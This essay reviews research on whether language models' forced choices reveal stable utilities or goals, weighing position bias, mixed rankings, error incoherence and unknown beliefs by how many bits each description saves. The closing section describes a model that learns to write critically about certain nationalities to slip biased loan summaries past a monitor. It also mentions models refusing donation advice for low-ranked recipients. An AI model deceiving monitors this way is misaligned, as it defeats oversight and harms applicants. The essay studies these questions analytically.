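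Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They say GPT-4o may deny valuing some countries' people more if asked outright, and they regard the forced choices as evidence of values that direct questions miss. They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with different languages, phrasings, typing errors, option labels and long passages of unrelated code, and the scores stayed highly correlated. But every variation kept the forced choice, so these tests don't address Khan and colleagues' objection.

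A single utility function could cover both formats if the differences in utility between countries are too small to matter when a neutral answer is available. Mazeika and colleagues model the utility of saving $N$ lives as $a \ln N + b$. If $a$ is the same for Japan and the United States, an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life means that the difference in utility between one Japanese life and one American life equals the difference between ten American lives and one. GPT-4o should then also answer "no preference" when asked whether to save one American or ten. If it doesn't, the two formats need different utility functions, which makes the description longer.

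Option order can also affect a model's choices. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders at $10,000 and the car in both orders at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that always answering "A" expresses indifference. As evidence, they report that averaging the answers over both orders gives much better predictions on held-out pairs.

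However, a plain position bias would have the same effects. If option A gets a fixed bonus that is smaller than the gap between $10,000 and the car, and smaller than the gap between the car and $1,000, the bonus decides only the close comparison. Averaging over both orders would cancel it and improve the fit. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting language models that judge texts, estimates this bonus as a separate number $b$ for each judge. The probability of choosing the option shown first is

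$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{second}}+b)}},$$

where $s$ is an option's score. The formula predicts the same answers whether $b$ expresses indifference or is just a habit.

### Position and association as rivals

The order of the options can decide a large share of a model's choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between texts. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the pairs in a run, with a median of 40%. Position matters most when the model has no other basis for choosing. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), Grok 3 chose among four meaningless labels whose order kept changing, and it took the first one all 50 times. Encoding those choices takes 100 bits under the uniform baseline, while the rule "take the first" predicts all of them.

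To compare position with scores, suppose a model judges 100 pairs of texts, each in both orders. It picks the same text both times in 60 pairs and whichever text comes first in the other 40.

| Description | Bits to correct 200 answers |
|---|---|
| Uniform baseline | 200 |
| Take the first option | 176 |
| Scores that ignore order | 80 |
| Scores plus a position bonus | 0 |

Stating the scores takes extra bits, but position alone is a poor alternative to them here. Using both removes the remaining errors. Mazeika and colleagues average over orders, which hides this improvement because it removes the position effect from the data.

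Some researchers also model how presentation order affects the same choices. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) infers how a model weighs two outcomes of running an emergency department. Its choice model includes a term for presentation order, and its design includes a benchmark that uses order alone. Most of these studies lack a mechanistic alternative of this kind.

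Word association would probably be a stronger rival explanation than position. A rule that scored each outcome by how pleasant its wording is would produce no preference cycles and could be much shorter than a list of 500 separate scores. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) measured associations between models' names and other words, but didn't fit them to choices between outcomes as an alternative to utilities. It also warns that associations don't always carry over to decisions. For example, GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favor men when selecting candidates for them.

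Researchers have also predicted choices from models' internal activations. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate an outcome's utility from the activations it produces, and in larger models the probes predicted choices almost as well as separately fitted scores. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* used a similar method on choices between tasks and found a direction in the activations that tracked preferences as prompts changed. A probe can score outcomes that nobody has asked the model about. But it only reads a number from the network, so a complete mechanistic description would also have to explain how the network computes that number.

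### More than one ranking

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single noisy ranking can account for the choices at all. They gave seven open-weight models 50 items in each of four tasks, with four wordings, both orders and random labels. If a model chooses $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time, a single ranking with equal noise on every item implies

$$p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk}),$$

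where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$. The models violated this condition more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

The test doesn't quite rule out the model Mazeika and colleagues used, because they let the noise differ between outcomes. Two outcomes with little noise can have a clear order, yet each may beat a third, very noisy outcome only slightly more than half the time. That violates the condition without creating a cycle. A cycle like the one with the athlete contradicts their model if each choice in it is the more frequent one.

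As an alternative to a single ranking, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of rankings, in which each answer is a noisy choice based on one randomly drawn ranking. The mixture often predicted held-out choices better. On the dilemmas about the car, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 across language models and was about 2.6 for people.

A second set of 50 scores takes about 400 bits at 8 bits each. Each task yields 9,800 answers even with one answer per condition, so a mixture can be the shorter description if the extra scores save more than about 0.04 bits per answer. But a mixture is a collection of goals, and no single goal explains the answers. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings, not that the network contains them.

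*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether a language model's answers are consistent across types of question by checking whether one utility function, measured in money, can fit them all. As the title indicates, the answers were inconsistent.

### From answers to actions

A utility function fitted to a model's choices is much more informative if it also predicts what the model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Those models only stated their choices, but in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. They still found stable preferences, such as for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and these were stronger and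 more coherent in more capable models.

Slama and colleagues asked models to advise users on donations, in separate queries from the ones that measured preferences. The advice closely followed the preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and the models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low. This is a fairly easy test, because giving advice is so similar to stating a preference. When correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn a donation, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. Slama and colleagues found no effect for any model on complex agentic tasks.

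Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. A panel of language models compared the work without seeing which outcome was promised. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%.

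The effort instruction saves about 0.22 bits per comparison, while the fitted utilities save about 0.0004. Over all 8,400 comparisons, the utilities would save less than 4 bits, far fewer than it would take to state them. "Write better when the prompt urges it" describes this behavior much better, without attributing a desired outcome to the model.

The promised outcomes did have some effect, though. When success would fund something plainly harmful, the models chose that work over unsponsored work only 40.5% of the time. They may have been reacting to harmful content in general, since Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

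Two other studies found more transfer. *Value Leakage* (2026) gave models an agentic task that led to a donation and found that how long they persisted depended on who would receive it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compared standard preference questionnaires with choices in three games about sharing resources. The questionnaires didn't consistently predict choices in the games, but a statistical model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Utilities inferred from actions may therefore be more useful than those inferred from answers, at least when the new situation resembles the old one.

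### Consistent errors and random ones

If a hidden goal explained a model's mistakes, the model should tend to make the same mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running models at least 30 times on the same question and splitting the error in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. On a question with four options, a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0. If a model is instead right 70% of the time and gives each wrong answer 10% of the time, the squared-error version has a bias term of 0.12 and a variance of 0.48, for a score of 0.8.

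Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Even on the same question, the longer half of a model's attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate, so the rise wasn't only because harder questions take longer.

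The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate an optimizer step by step. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it steadily. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent often can't undo its actions and try again.

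These results suggest that a stable wrong goal doesn't explain most of the errors, but they don't show that the assigned goal predicts badly. The model with a score of 0.8 is right 70% of the time, so predicting its answer from the correct one takes about 1.36 bits instead of 2. The model with a score of 0 is perfectly consistent, but its answer is predicted by "always answer B" and not at all by the assigned goal.

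On long tasks, random variation limits how much any description can compress. Suppose an agent chooses among four actions and takes the one that best serves its goal 95% of the time early on, but only 80% later. Describing the agent by its goal then saves 1.63 bits per action over the uniform baseline early on, but only 0.96 later. A mechanistic description can compress better only if it predicts some of the variation, for instance from the agent's tendency to repeat an earlier mistake. The study measured results, not individual actions, so it can't show how often that happens.

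Hägele and colleagues also note that their tasks had well-specified objectives. They expect that if developers trained models on the wrong objective, bias would make up most of the error as the models became more capable.

### Unknown beliefs

Consistent behavior does not establish what a model believes or is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why this matters for recognizing strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to get something. Labeling an example as strategic deception requires claims about the system's beliefs and goals, and they think the facts about current language models may not settle those claims.

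They compare a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly skeptical.

Smith and colleagues give a machine learning example of a model that summarizes loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavored applicants in more critical language. This behavior could come from a goal of getting biased decisions past the monitor, or from a reflex to write critically about certain nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that the model learned the reflex, because the training environment was so narrow.

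An experimenter could separate the two by telling the model that the monitor is gone. If it still avoids mentioning nationality, the reflex predicts its behavior better, unless the model doesn't believe the experimenter. Smith and colleagues show that prompts can also seem to change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest report of a new belief. A prompt can instead start a role-play, which makes it unclear whether the goal belongs to the model or to the character.

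The planner–reward theorem showed that the same behavior can fit opposite goals under different planners. Different beliefs have a similar effect even if the planner is fixed. Suppose a model must decide whether a patient is ill, and let $p$ be its probability of illness. If a missed illness costs $c_{FN}$ and a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, diagnosing illness minimizes the expected cost when

$$p\,c_{FN} > (1-p)\,c_{FP}.$$

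If the model diagnoses illness when its probability of illness is $p = 0.3$, it must weight a missed illness at least 2.3 times as heavily as a false alarm. If its probability was actually 0.6, it could make the same diagnosis while weighting a false alarm more heavily than a missed illness.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by asking for the probability in a separate query and then fitting the costs to the model's decisions. They tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 on four diagnosis tasks, and found that the decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with the fitted costs. Their results changed little when they asked for the probabilities in other ways. The method still assumes that the model bases its decision on the probability it reports.

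That assumption matters more when we count bits. A whole-number percentage takes up to 6.7 bits to record, while a choice among "ill", "not ill" and "defer" takes 1.6. The costs can therefore compress the decisions only if the reported probability counts as an input, or if a shorter rule predicts it from the patient's record.

Even then, with only two possible diagnoses, the goal "minimize these costs" predicts the same decisions as the rule "diagnose illness above 30%", and each takes one number to state. The two descriptions can predict different decisions when the costs change. Yamin and colleagues put new costs in the prompt, and all of their models had difficulty applying them. A fixed threshold would explain a failure to adjust, but so would a model that interpreted the new costs correctly and still minimized its own.
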